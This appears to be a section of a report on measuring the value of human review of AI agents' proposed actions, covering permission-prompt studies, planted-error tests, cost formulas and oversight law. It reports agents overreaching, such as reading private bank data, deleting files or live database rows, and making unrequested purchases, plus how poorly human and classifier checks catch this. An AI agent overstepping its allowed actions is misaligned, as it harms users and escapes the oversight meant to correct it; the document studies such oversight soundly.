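A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they cannot tell wrong proposals from sound ones, or because they can but need a lot of evidence before refusing. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the reviewer distinguishes the two kinds of proposal. Response bias is the reviewer's tendency to favor one answer, and its usual measure, the criterion, shows how much evidence they need before they refuse.

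Both come from the catch rate and the false block rate. Let *z* convert a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false block rate)

criterion = −½ × (*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false block rate))

A positive criterion means the reviewer leans toward approving. These formulas assume that the evidence from wrong proposals follows one bell curve and the evidence from sound proposals follows another of equal width.

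Ada, the shop's careful reviewer, has a *d′* of 3.7, and Ben has one of 0.3. Someone who refuses 3% of everything at random has a *d′* of zero. The weak reviewer in the table has a *d′* of 1.6, well above chance, and a criterion of 1.9. That person can often tell when something is wrong but refuses only the most blatant cases. With a neutral criterion of zero, they would catch 79% of errors and refuse 21% of sound proposals, while Ben would catch only 57% and refuse 43%. New instructions might be enough to help the weak reviewer, but Ben needs training or better information about each proposal.

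### What happens when errors are rare

Experiments on visual search show that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searched medical scans, simulated luggage or simple shapes for a target that appeared either in about half of the trials or in 1 to 30% of them. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present. The standardized difference was 1.80, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell whether a target was present, showed no reliable change. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30 and 40%.

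A stricter threshold for refusing is partly a sensible response to how rare errors are. If Ada reviewed an agent that made one error in 1,000 proposals, she would refuse about 13 sound proposals for every error she caught. A reviewer who finds that nearly all of their refusals were mistakes will tend to refuse less. That usually saves trouble, but it isn't worth the risk if the rare error would delete a production database.

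Laboratory figures may overstate the effect for people who review agents. The shift was larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and people who review agents seldom get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reversed, and participants began to assign items to the rare category more often. Caruso and colleagues also found that small studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and they could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. Expertise gives no clear protection, though, since they found no reliable difference between novices and professional radiologists or airport screeners.

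### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic's test with planted commands, published in August 2026, starts from the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in ordinary use. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. The two percentages don't show whether the agent made fewer bad requests, users became less careful, or standing rules changed which requests reached them.

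During a coding session, each of the 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior mattered. Anthropic also ran its automated classifier on the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
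| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%), while the classifier caught 89%. If both had checked each command, together they would have caught only 89.6%. The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed (6 out of 116, or 5%) than the ones it blocked (137 out of 937, or 15%). A second check adds most when it catches errors that the first misses, which these testers rarely did.

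The catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce such a decline, and months of use may lower the rate further. But Anthropic does not report how many testers the 5% figure covers or whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If the position was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

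#### How far to trust the result

Because the testers had no project of their own to lose, they may have read less carefully than a developer with a live customer database would. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more attentive than usual. So the study is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command during routine work, but weaker evidence that they do so 86% of the time in their own projects.

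Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agent and made the classifier. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on his blog in August 2026 that he accepts that constant confirmations wear people out. But he pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks through planted instructions.

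A catch rate also needs to be read alongside a false block rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of errors. Anthropic gives no false block rate for the testers, but it did publish one for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, a catch rate of 83%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. In the same article, the company conceded that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was arguably a step backwards.

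The equation gives another reason to be cautious about applying the 13.6% to ordinary use. If real users caught dangerous commands at that rate and never refused a harmless one, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all prompts were dangerous. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for routine commands. Either most refusals in ordinary use concern harmless commands, perhaps because the user wanted something else, or users catch a larger share of dangerous commands than the testers did, and we can't tell which from the 97% figure.

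Each tester also saw only one planted command, which is a good way to estimate an average over many people but doesn't show any individual's catch rate. The same 13.6% would result if about one tester in seven caught everything and the rest caught nothing, or if every tester had the same small chance of catching a planted command. An employer with five reviewers needs to know which is closer to the truth, because replacing or retraining one person helps only if reviewers differ.

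### A study with a much higher catch rate

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Yan preregistered the analysis plan before collecting data. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. The "overreach" actions included reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

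One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had already screened the actions, allowing 8 automatically and passing 10 to the participant. All 7 overreach actions were among those 10, so people made the final decision on them in both groups. Yan reports that people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and people with automated screening blocked 53.9%. The counts behind those percentages, some of them worked out from the completion rates in the paper, are:

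| | Person decided every action | Model screened first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Prompts per participant | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% |
| Overreach actions refused | 142 of 238 | 166 of 308 |
| Required actions refused, out of those shown | 22 of 374 (6%) | 15 of 132 (11%) |
| Approval rate over all prompts | 73% | 59% |

The people with screening refused a slightly smaller share of the overreach than the others did, although their lower approval rate (59% against 73%) makes them look stricter. Their approval rate was lower mainly because the model had removed eight harmless actions from the queue, leaving a higher proportion of bad ones. The gap of about six points between the two catch rates may be chance, and Yan's statistical tests compare each of these groups with a third one, not with each other.

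The 35 people in that third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it 67% of the time. Including actions their rules decided automatically, the group blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 40%. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so surveying the reviewers would not have shown that one arrangement protected them less.

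#### Why 60% and not 14%

The conditions for Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants differed in several ways, and comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of those differences. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Research on rare targets predicts that Anthropic's testers would miss more. Yan's participants also had nothing to do except supervise, and those who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were in the middle of a coding task when the prompts interrupted them.

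The requests were also easier to understand. Yan described each action in plain language with the amount or recipient, while a coding agent typically asks for approval of a technical command. Yan also asked participants beforehand how they would feel about an assistant buying extras or reading private messages without being asked, which may have made them watch for those actions.

Session length can't fully explain the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. A lack of real consequences can't fully explain it either, because nothing was at stake in Yan's simulation. The difference in error type should have narrowed the gap, since a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than $12 of travel insurance. Together, the two results show only that catch rates depend heavily on the setting, so a figure from someone else's reviewers is a poor substitute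 for testing one's own.

Catch rates also varied within Yan's study. Among people who decided on every action, 27 of 34 (79%) refused to let the assistant announce their trip in public, but only 4 of 34 (12%) refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight. The same people made both decisions in the same session, using the same screen. Some may have wanted the call. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, so approving one fails to enforce the task's limits but is not always a mistake by the user's own standards.

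### How to run a test with planted errors

Airports have tested screeners on known threats for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and the system records the hit or miss. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the practice. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take further training and pass a test before they return to work. Real bombs are so rare that a screener's ordinary record would be almost no evidence of whether they could find one.

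An operator can do the same with an agent's proposals. The planted errors should be mistakes that the agent has made or could plausibly make, such as a refund to the wrong customer. They should appear in the normal queue, look like the other proposals, and have no effect no matter what the reviewer decides. The safest method is Anthropic's, in which only the displayed text is false. If a planted proposal has to pass through the real system, something other than the reviewer must block it, and the operator should test that block before planting anything.

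The errors should also vary in kind and difficulty. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a *d′* of 1.1. A test with only four-point errors would have made the same experts look considerably better.

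*EduPanel* reports both rates, which prevents a reviewer from earning a high score by refusing everything. In a live queue, the operator can estimate the false block rate by having a second person check a sample of the refusals. The operator should also score what the reviewer did rather than what they noticed, so a reviewer who feels uneasy about a payment but approves it anyway has missed the error. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a false rating but rarely changed their own rating.

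The number of planted errors determines how much the result can show. For a reviewer who catches 80% of them, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Ten cases are too few to tell a good reviewer from one who misses half of all errors. Fifty is a reasonable minimum for one reviewer and one action class, but the shop would struggle to reach it quickly. Its reviewer sees 400 record updates a month and intervenes in 16. If those 16 were the only errors, planting 50 more in one month would raise the share of wrong updates from 4% to about 15%, which would make the reviewer more alert than usual. Planting ten a month keeps the share near 6% but takes five months. An operator can get an average sooner by pooling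 several reviewers, but won't learn which errors each one misses.

### How planted errors change the reviewer

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding planted trials, each with a T and immediate feedback, raised the share of Ts that the students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Planting errors may therefore improve review as well as measure it. If it does, the catch rate is likely to fall below the measured rate when an operator stops planting errors.

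Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback also helped people find rare ones but increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. An operator who plants errors to sharpen attention should check whether false blocks increase and compare the cost with that of a second reviewer.

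Telling reviewers that tests occur, but not when, avoids deceiving them about their job and probably keeps them more attentive. However, it also gives them a reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a problem. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, professional screeners at one European airport rated 600 projected threat images, and 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%, but screeners may have scored some of those hits by recognizing a fake image. Reviewers could likewise recognize planted refunds that have round amounts or invented customer names.

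### What a planted error cannot show

In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues found a more basic limit. They had 160 students look for either a T or an O. For some students, every planted trial contained the same letter. These students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other, even though they knew that both could appear. Finding letters on a screen is very different from reviewing database commands, but the result suggests that practice on planted errors improves detection of similar errors and may do nothing for unfamiliar ones.

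Measurement has the same limit as training. An operator can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and those tend to be ones people already know how to recognize. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted duplicate refunds might miss every refund in a new kind of fraud, and planting more duplicates would not reduce that uncertainty. The confidence intervals in the table cover only chance variation among errors of the kinds tested.

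Even for familiar errors, the overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors planted. Suppose the shop's reviewer catches 90% of refunds with the wrong amount and 30% of refunds to the wrong person. If the operator plants equal numbers of each, the measured catch rate is 60%. But if four in five real errors involve the amount, the reviewer catches 78% of real errors. The operator can correct for this by weighting each kind of error by how often it really occurs, if someone has kept a record of the errors found later.

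Some errors are also invisible at the checkpoint. If the agent has read an outdated customer record, its proposed refund may look correct on the reviewer's screen. If a reviewer misses a planted error of this kind, the fault lies with the information provided rather than the reviewer. The operator needs to confirm that a careful person could have found each planted error with the information and time available.

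A planted error never takes effect, so the test also doesn't measure how much catching an error is worth. Catching 90% of misspelled street names may save the shop less than catching 20% of refunds to the wrong account. To estimate the value of either, the shop needs to know what happens when the action goes ahead.

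## The view that review is worth what it changes in outcomes

On this view, reviewing an agent's work is useful only when it changes what the agent does and the change improves the result. Economists value a safeguard in a similar way, by comparing what happens with and without it. Business forecasters apply the same test to managers who adjust a computer's sales forecast, and keep the adjustment only if it brings the forecast closer to actual sales.

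### The value of one review

A reviewer can stop a wrong action, which avoids a loss, or block a sound one, which causes a different loss. Either way, the reviewer's time and the delay cost something. Let *e*, *c* and *b* again stand for the error rate, catch rate and false block rate. Let *L* be the average loss that the shop avoids when the reviewer stops a wrong action, *K* the cost of blocking a sound one, and *t* the cost of time and delay. The average value of a review is

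*V* = *e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *b* × *K* − *t*

Suppose 2% of an agent's refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs the shop $400. The reviewer refuses 1% of the sound refunds, at $50 each in complaints and rework, and time and delay cost $3 per case. Here are two reviewers who differ only in their catch rate, the second of which matches Anthropic's testers:

| | Catches 50% of errors | Catches 13.6% of errors |
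|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $4.00 | $1.09 |
| Cost of wrong blocks | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| Time and delay | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| **Value per case** | **+$0.51** | **−$2.40** |
| Approval rate | 98.0% | 98.7% |

Over 10,000 refunds, the first reviewer saves the shop about $5,100 and the second costs it about $24,000, although the second has the slightly higher approval rate. At these prices, a reviewer has to catch about 44% of the errors to cover the cost of the review.

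*L* covers only the loss that review avoids. If the shop would recover half of the money from wrong refunds anyway, *L* is $200, and even the first reviewer costs $1.49 more per case than they save.

### Which cases are worth reviewing

The same reasoning can set a cutoff for individual cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads figures from financial documents. Let *q* be the chance that it has read a field correctly, and *r* the chance that the field is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting the field costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, and reviewing it costs *t* + *r* × *L*, so review is cheaper only if

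*q* < 1 − *r* − *t* ÷ *L*

If a review costs $3 and leaves 1% of fields wrong, a field where an error costs $40 is worth reviewing only when the software's chance of being right is below 91.5%. If an error costs $4,000, the cutoff rises to 98.9%. A firm that sends every field below 95% to a person will therefore review too many fields where errors cost little and too few where they cost a lot.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this arithmetic. Its instructions set the time lost at 27 minutes for a full check and 10 hours for an error that escaped, so checking saved time only if the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. Across 540 sessions, the model nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near the break-even point. At a 5% error rate, where both choices lose almost the same amount of time on average, it checked every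 line in 54% of reviews. The 4.5% figure assumes that a full check finds the error. The break-even error rate rises to 9% if the reviewer finds half of the errors, and to about 33% if the reviewer finds 13.6% of them.

An operator with few reviewers can rank cases by expected saving and review from the top until the next case would cost more than it saves. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that reviewing in this order minimizes total cost for any given number of reviews, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. The average saving can therefore be positive even when many reviews lose money. The shop's reviews might be worth $0.51 on average because it gains $10 on each of the largest fifth of its refunds and loses just under $2 on each of the others.

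The ranking works only if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, READY, on which the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Reviewers' skill matters too, because a review that fails to fix an error takes as much time as one that succeeds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food assistance payments in the United States. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that an AI system flagged, and 21 met it when reviewers corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of cases that the AI had not flagged raised those numbers to 24 and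 27.

### The results that nobody sees

In the formula for *V*, the error rate and catch rate appear together only as *e* × *c*, the share of cases in which the reviewer stops a real error. Missed errors don't affect *V*, because they would have happened without the reviewer too. The shop could therefore calculate the value of review without planting errors if it knew which of its reviewer's refusals were right.

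An organization usually doesn't know how many of its reviewers' refusals were right. Suppose a reviewer refused 20 of 1,000 refunds, and review cost $3,000 in time and delay. If all 20 refusals were right, they avoided $8,000 of losses, so review gained $5 per case. If all 20 were wrong, blocking those refunds cost another $1,000, so review lost $4 per case. The log would look the same in both cases, and for any mix of right and wrong refusals.

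*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Alexander D'Amour met the same problem when he advised a company that made small loans (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). He could check the software against repayment records when it would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, but not when it would have approved a loan that the officer refused, because that loan was never made. Similarly, when a reviewer refuses an agent's proposal, there is no record of what would have happened if the reviewer had approved it.

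How serious the problem is depends on the action. If the agent proposes refunding $90 on an $80 order, anyone can see the error by comparing the two numbers, whether or not the refund is paid. But if the reviewer rejects a goodwill refund because the customer seems unlikely to come back even with it, no one can find out whether the reviewer was right without paying it.

Approved cases are often a poor guide to refused ones, because the reviewer may have acted on something that isn't in the log, such as a phone call with the customer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for how well an algorithm would have performed. Lakkaraju and colleagues address part of the problem by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. If the shop assigns refunds at random to a lenient reviewer and a strict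 one, the lenient reviewer will approve many refunds of the kind the strict one refuses, and the shop can see how those turned out.

A second difficulty is that operators send their hardest cases to review. Suppose an agent escalates 200 difficult cases, 20% of which are wrong, and the reviewer cuts that to 10%. Of the 1,500 cases that nobody reviews, 3% are wrong. Someone who compared the final error rates (10% against 3%) might conclude that review more than triples the error rate, although it prevented 20 mistakes.

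### Skipping review at random

The most direct way to address both difficulties is to remove review from some cases at random. The shop would choose a class of actions in which no single mistake can do much damage. Before anyone looked at the cases, software would randomly select half of them to go ahead without review. The shop would then follow up every case in the same way and compare the average cost in the two groups, including repairs, complaints and delay. Because chance decides which cases skip review, neither group is harder on average. The group without review also shows what happens to proposals that a reviewer would have refused.

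The trial has to be large. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 cases in each group. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors lowers the rate only to 1.73%, and detecting that takes about 39,000 cases in each group. If review is worth $0.51 per case, going without it for 2,300 cases costs the shop only about $1,200.

Such a trial also assumes that the decision in one case doesn't affect the results of others. This assumption can fail if reviewers work more carefully because they have half as many cases, or if fraudsters discover that half of all refunds now go through unchecked.

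Sometimes the law or the stakes require a person to decide every case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for that situation and uses it to analyze a trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Software calculated a recommendation from a risk score for every hearing, but the judge saw it only in a random share of them. The judge made the final decision in every hearing.

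Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of hearings when they hadn't seen it and 24% when they had, but seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the outcomes of people the judges released to estimate limits on how well the recommendations would have done alone. For two of the three outcomes they studied, failing to return to court and committing a new violent crime, the recommendations alone would have misclassified significantly more people than the judges did. So the human decision was worth keeping in Dane County, even though the advice added little. The analysis used interim data from one county and a simple scoring formula, so it can't show how a reviewer would compare with a current AI agent.

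### Recording each judgment separately

The Wisconsin design depends on having an unaltered recommendation for every case. An agent's operator can meet this requirement by saving each proposal before the reviewer sees or edits it. D'Amour explains that a reviewer's unaided decision is harder to recover, because an operator can rerun software on last year's cases but can't find out what a reviewer who saw the agent's proposal would have decided without it.

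One solution is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective oversight of AI systems that build and defend software, proposes this. The operator can then count how often the reviewer and the machine disagree. Working out an answer takes longer than checking one, so this method suits a sample better than a whole queue.

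Another is a blind second review. The shop could mix its 20 refused refunds with some approved ones and give them to a colleague who sees neither the agent's proposal nor the first decision. If the colleague agrees with the reviewer on 10 of the 20 refusals, the estimate is about +$0.50 per case. With only 20 refusals, though, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are right runs from 30% to 70%, which puts the value between −$1.30 and +$2.30 per case. The colleague may also make the same mistakes as the reviewer, especially if the same manager trained them both.

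### Scoring each step against the one before

Forecast value added is the change in a forecast's accuracy that comes from one step of the process. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes how to calculate it. For each product and week, a company records actual sales, the computer's forecast, the final forecast after managers' adjustments, and a naive forecast that repeats the last observed figure. It then compares the average percentage error of the three forecasts. In Gilliland's example, the naive forecast is off by 50%, the computer's by 40% and the managers' by 42%, so the computer reduces the error by ten percentage points and the managers' adjustments raise it by two. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found that adjustments at real companies typically helped for only just over half of products.

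An operator could score an agent's workflow in the same way, in dollars instead of percentage error. Suppose the shop adds an automated check that corrects 80% of the agent's errors at almost no cost, and then sends every case to the reviewer who catches 50%:

| Step | Average cost per case | Value added by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $8.00 | |
| Automated check | $1.60 | +$6.40 |
| Reviewer | $4.30 | −$2.70 |

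The same reviewer was worth +$0.51 when working directly after the agent. After the automated check, only 0.4% of cases are still wrong, which leaves too few errors for the reviewer to catch. The value of review therefore depends on what comes before it, so an operator who adds a check should measure the reviewer's value again.

Forecasters see the actual sales figures whichever forecast the company used, so they can score both forecasts against the same result and don't face the selective labels problem. The method also works well for agents that classify documents or enter data, because the right answer is the same whether or not a reviewer changes the agent's answer. For payments and messages, the shop would need to combine it with a random trial or a blind second review. Gilliland also warns that small differences may be due to chance, and that an average can hide products where the managers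 help a great deal.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of them from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The same team's successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results. Both report Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

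| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effects measured | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effects) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. An operator deciding whether to remove a reviewer most needs to know whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In the 2024 analysis, adding a person made results worse when the AI was stronger (−0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was stronger (+0.46).

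In one experiment covered in the 2024 analysis, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the hotel reviews by themselves and 69% with the AI's help, which was four points below the AI alone. On birds, they scored 81% by themselves and 90% with the AI's help, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

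The averages are uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants in most of the experiments were never told how their decisions had turned out. It found tentative evidence that the human–AI combination did better when participants were told. The 2026 figure comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage of its automated process.

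The experiments also differ from review at a checkpoint because most participants received advice and then chose an answer themselves, whereas a reviewer often just approves or refuses an action. Most of the measures don't weight mistakes by severity, so a reviewer who lowered average accuracy but prevented the few most serious errors would look harmful. The results give good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but they aren't enough to determine how useful any particular reviewer is.

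### Feedback on jobs that have already failed

A more favorable result comes from Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, who gave AI agents 322 real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Expert freelancers graded each result against a list of criteria. When a job failed, the agent could try again with the expert's comments:

| Agent's model | Passed at first | Passed after feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
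|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

*UpBench* gave agents feedback only after an expert had marked the job as a failure. It therefore measures how well agents use comments on known failures, which is only part of review. A reviewer at a checkpoint has to find the failures first, and may send back good work by mistake.

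Some of the gain may also come from trying again. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave the agents a second attempt without feedback. If 10% of Claude's failed jobs would have passed on a plain retry, the comments account for about 13 of the 23 percentage points. The models date from 2025 and had few tools, so newer agents would probably start from higher pass rates.

Yi and colleagues also give a rule that feedback is worth its cost only if the job is worth at least the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If grading and feedback cost $20 per job and raise Claude's pass rate by 11.5 percentage points, they justify their cost on jobs worth more than about $174. If half that gain would have come from a free retry, the threshold doubles to about $348.

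### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic has published one of the few comparisons of outcomes from real agent work. It studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and rated how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions where the user approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of sessions where an automated classifier reviewed them. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

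This result points in the same direction as the company's planted-command study, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. Riskier work would cause more harm even if manual approval were the better safeguard.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both cause severe harm equally often. Suppose manual and automatic modes had the same number of sessions, and five sessions in each caused severe harm. If the safety systems flagged 79 manual sessions and 208 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of severe harm among flagged sessions would be 5 ÷ 79 = 6.3% and 5 ÷ 208 = 2.4%. Anthropic gives no counts that would rule this out.

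The comparison is also between a person and a classifier, so even a randomized trial of the same kind would show only which of them prevents more harm. A reviewer who does worse than the classifier could still be much better than no check at all. As for how much review slows work, Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated mode submit about 25% more code changes. That figure has the same weakness, since faster teams may have been the first to switch.

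### When the worst loss is rare

All of these comparisons can miss the disasters that operators fear most, because none may happen during the trial. Defenders of routine review argue that it works like insurance, so a trial without a disaster doesn't prove that the review was wasted.

The value of a review depends heavily on the assumed loss. With every other number from the refund example unchanged:

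| Loss per wrong action | Catches 50% of errors | Catches 13.6% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$2.49 | −$3.22 |
| $400 | +$0.51 | −$2.40 |
| $1,000 | +$6.51 | −$0.77 |
| $5,000 | +$46.51 | +$10.11 |

The first reviewer breaks even if a typical mistake costs $349, and the second if it costs about $1,283. Two managers who agree on every measured rate could still disagree about whether to keep either reviewer if one thinks a typical mistake costs $300 and the other thinks it costs $2,000.

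Rare disasters make this much worse. Suppose that, besides the ordinary errors, one action in 100,000 would destroy the shop's payment records at a cost of $5 million, and that the weaker reviewer catches 13.6% of those too. Review then saves another $6.80 per case on average, which turns a loss of $2.40 into a gain of $4.40. If the true chance is one in a million, review saves only another $0.68 and still loses money. Review breaks even at a chance of about one in 283,000. To show that the risk is below that level, the shop would need around 850,000 cases without review and without a disaster. A trial of 2,300 cases without a disaster can't rule out a risk of one in 770.

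This is a good reason not to run random trials on actions that could be catastrophic, and not to treat a trial on small refunds as evidence about large ones. It also helps explain why Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes despite reporting a 13.6% catch rate, since even a weak reviewer may be worth paying a few dollars for when the possible loss is large enough.

However large the possible loss, review is worthwhile only if it makes an error less likely. In the rule for document fields, *t* ÷ *L* shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, which leaves *q* < 1 − *r*. Imagining a bigger loss is therefore not enough to justify reviewing everything. People tend to miss rare targets, so the reviewer might catch only 2% of the disasters. For a $5 million loss with a risk of one in 100,000, review would then save only $1.00 more per case, and the shop would still lose $1.40.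 An operator worried about such a loss might do better to take away the agent's permission to delete payment records.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends estimating the loss, the cost of review and the error left after review, or setting them through a documented policy process. Writing down the assumed loss at least lets other people challenge it, including by asking whose losses the operator has counted. D'Amour notes that a lender loses money when it wrongly approves a loan, but most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. A bank that counts only its own losses could therefore find a strict reviewer profitable even when the reviewer's mistakes harm creditworthy applicants.

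## The view that review gives authority and accountability

A bank might find that its loan officers never improved an agent's decisions, even counting applicants' losses as well as its own. If it then stopped the reviews, a refused applicant could still object that nobody with the power to approve the loan had looked at the application. Similarly, appeal courts uphold most of the judgments they review, but few people would abolish appeals to save money.

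This objection rests on two ideas. The first is that an organization owes the people it affects a decision by someone who can hear their side and depart from the usual rule. The second is that somebody must answer for the decision, which is fair only if that person could have decided differently. Neither idea depends on how often the person intervenes. Wei You Pan accepts in The Business Times that banks may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if interventions are rare. People who hold this view use approval and rejection rates to check whether reviewers can really change decisions, not whether the review saves more than it costs.

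### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. These include software for selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, but probably not the shop's refund agent. Providers must supply these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

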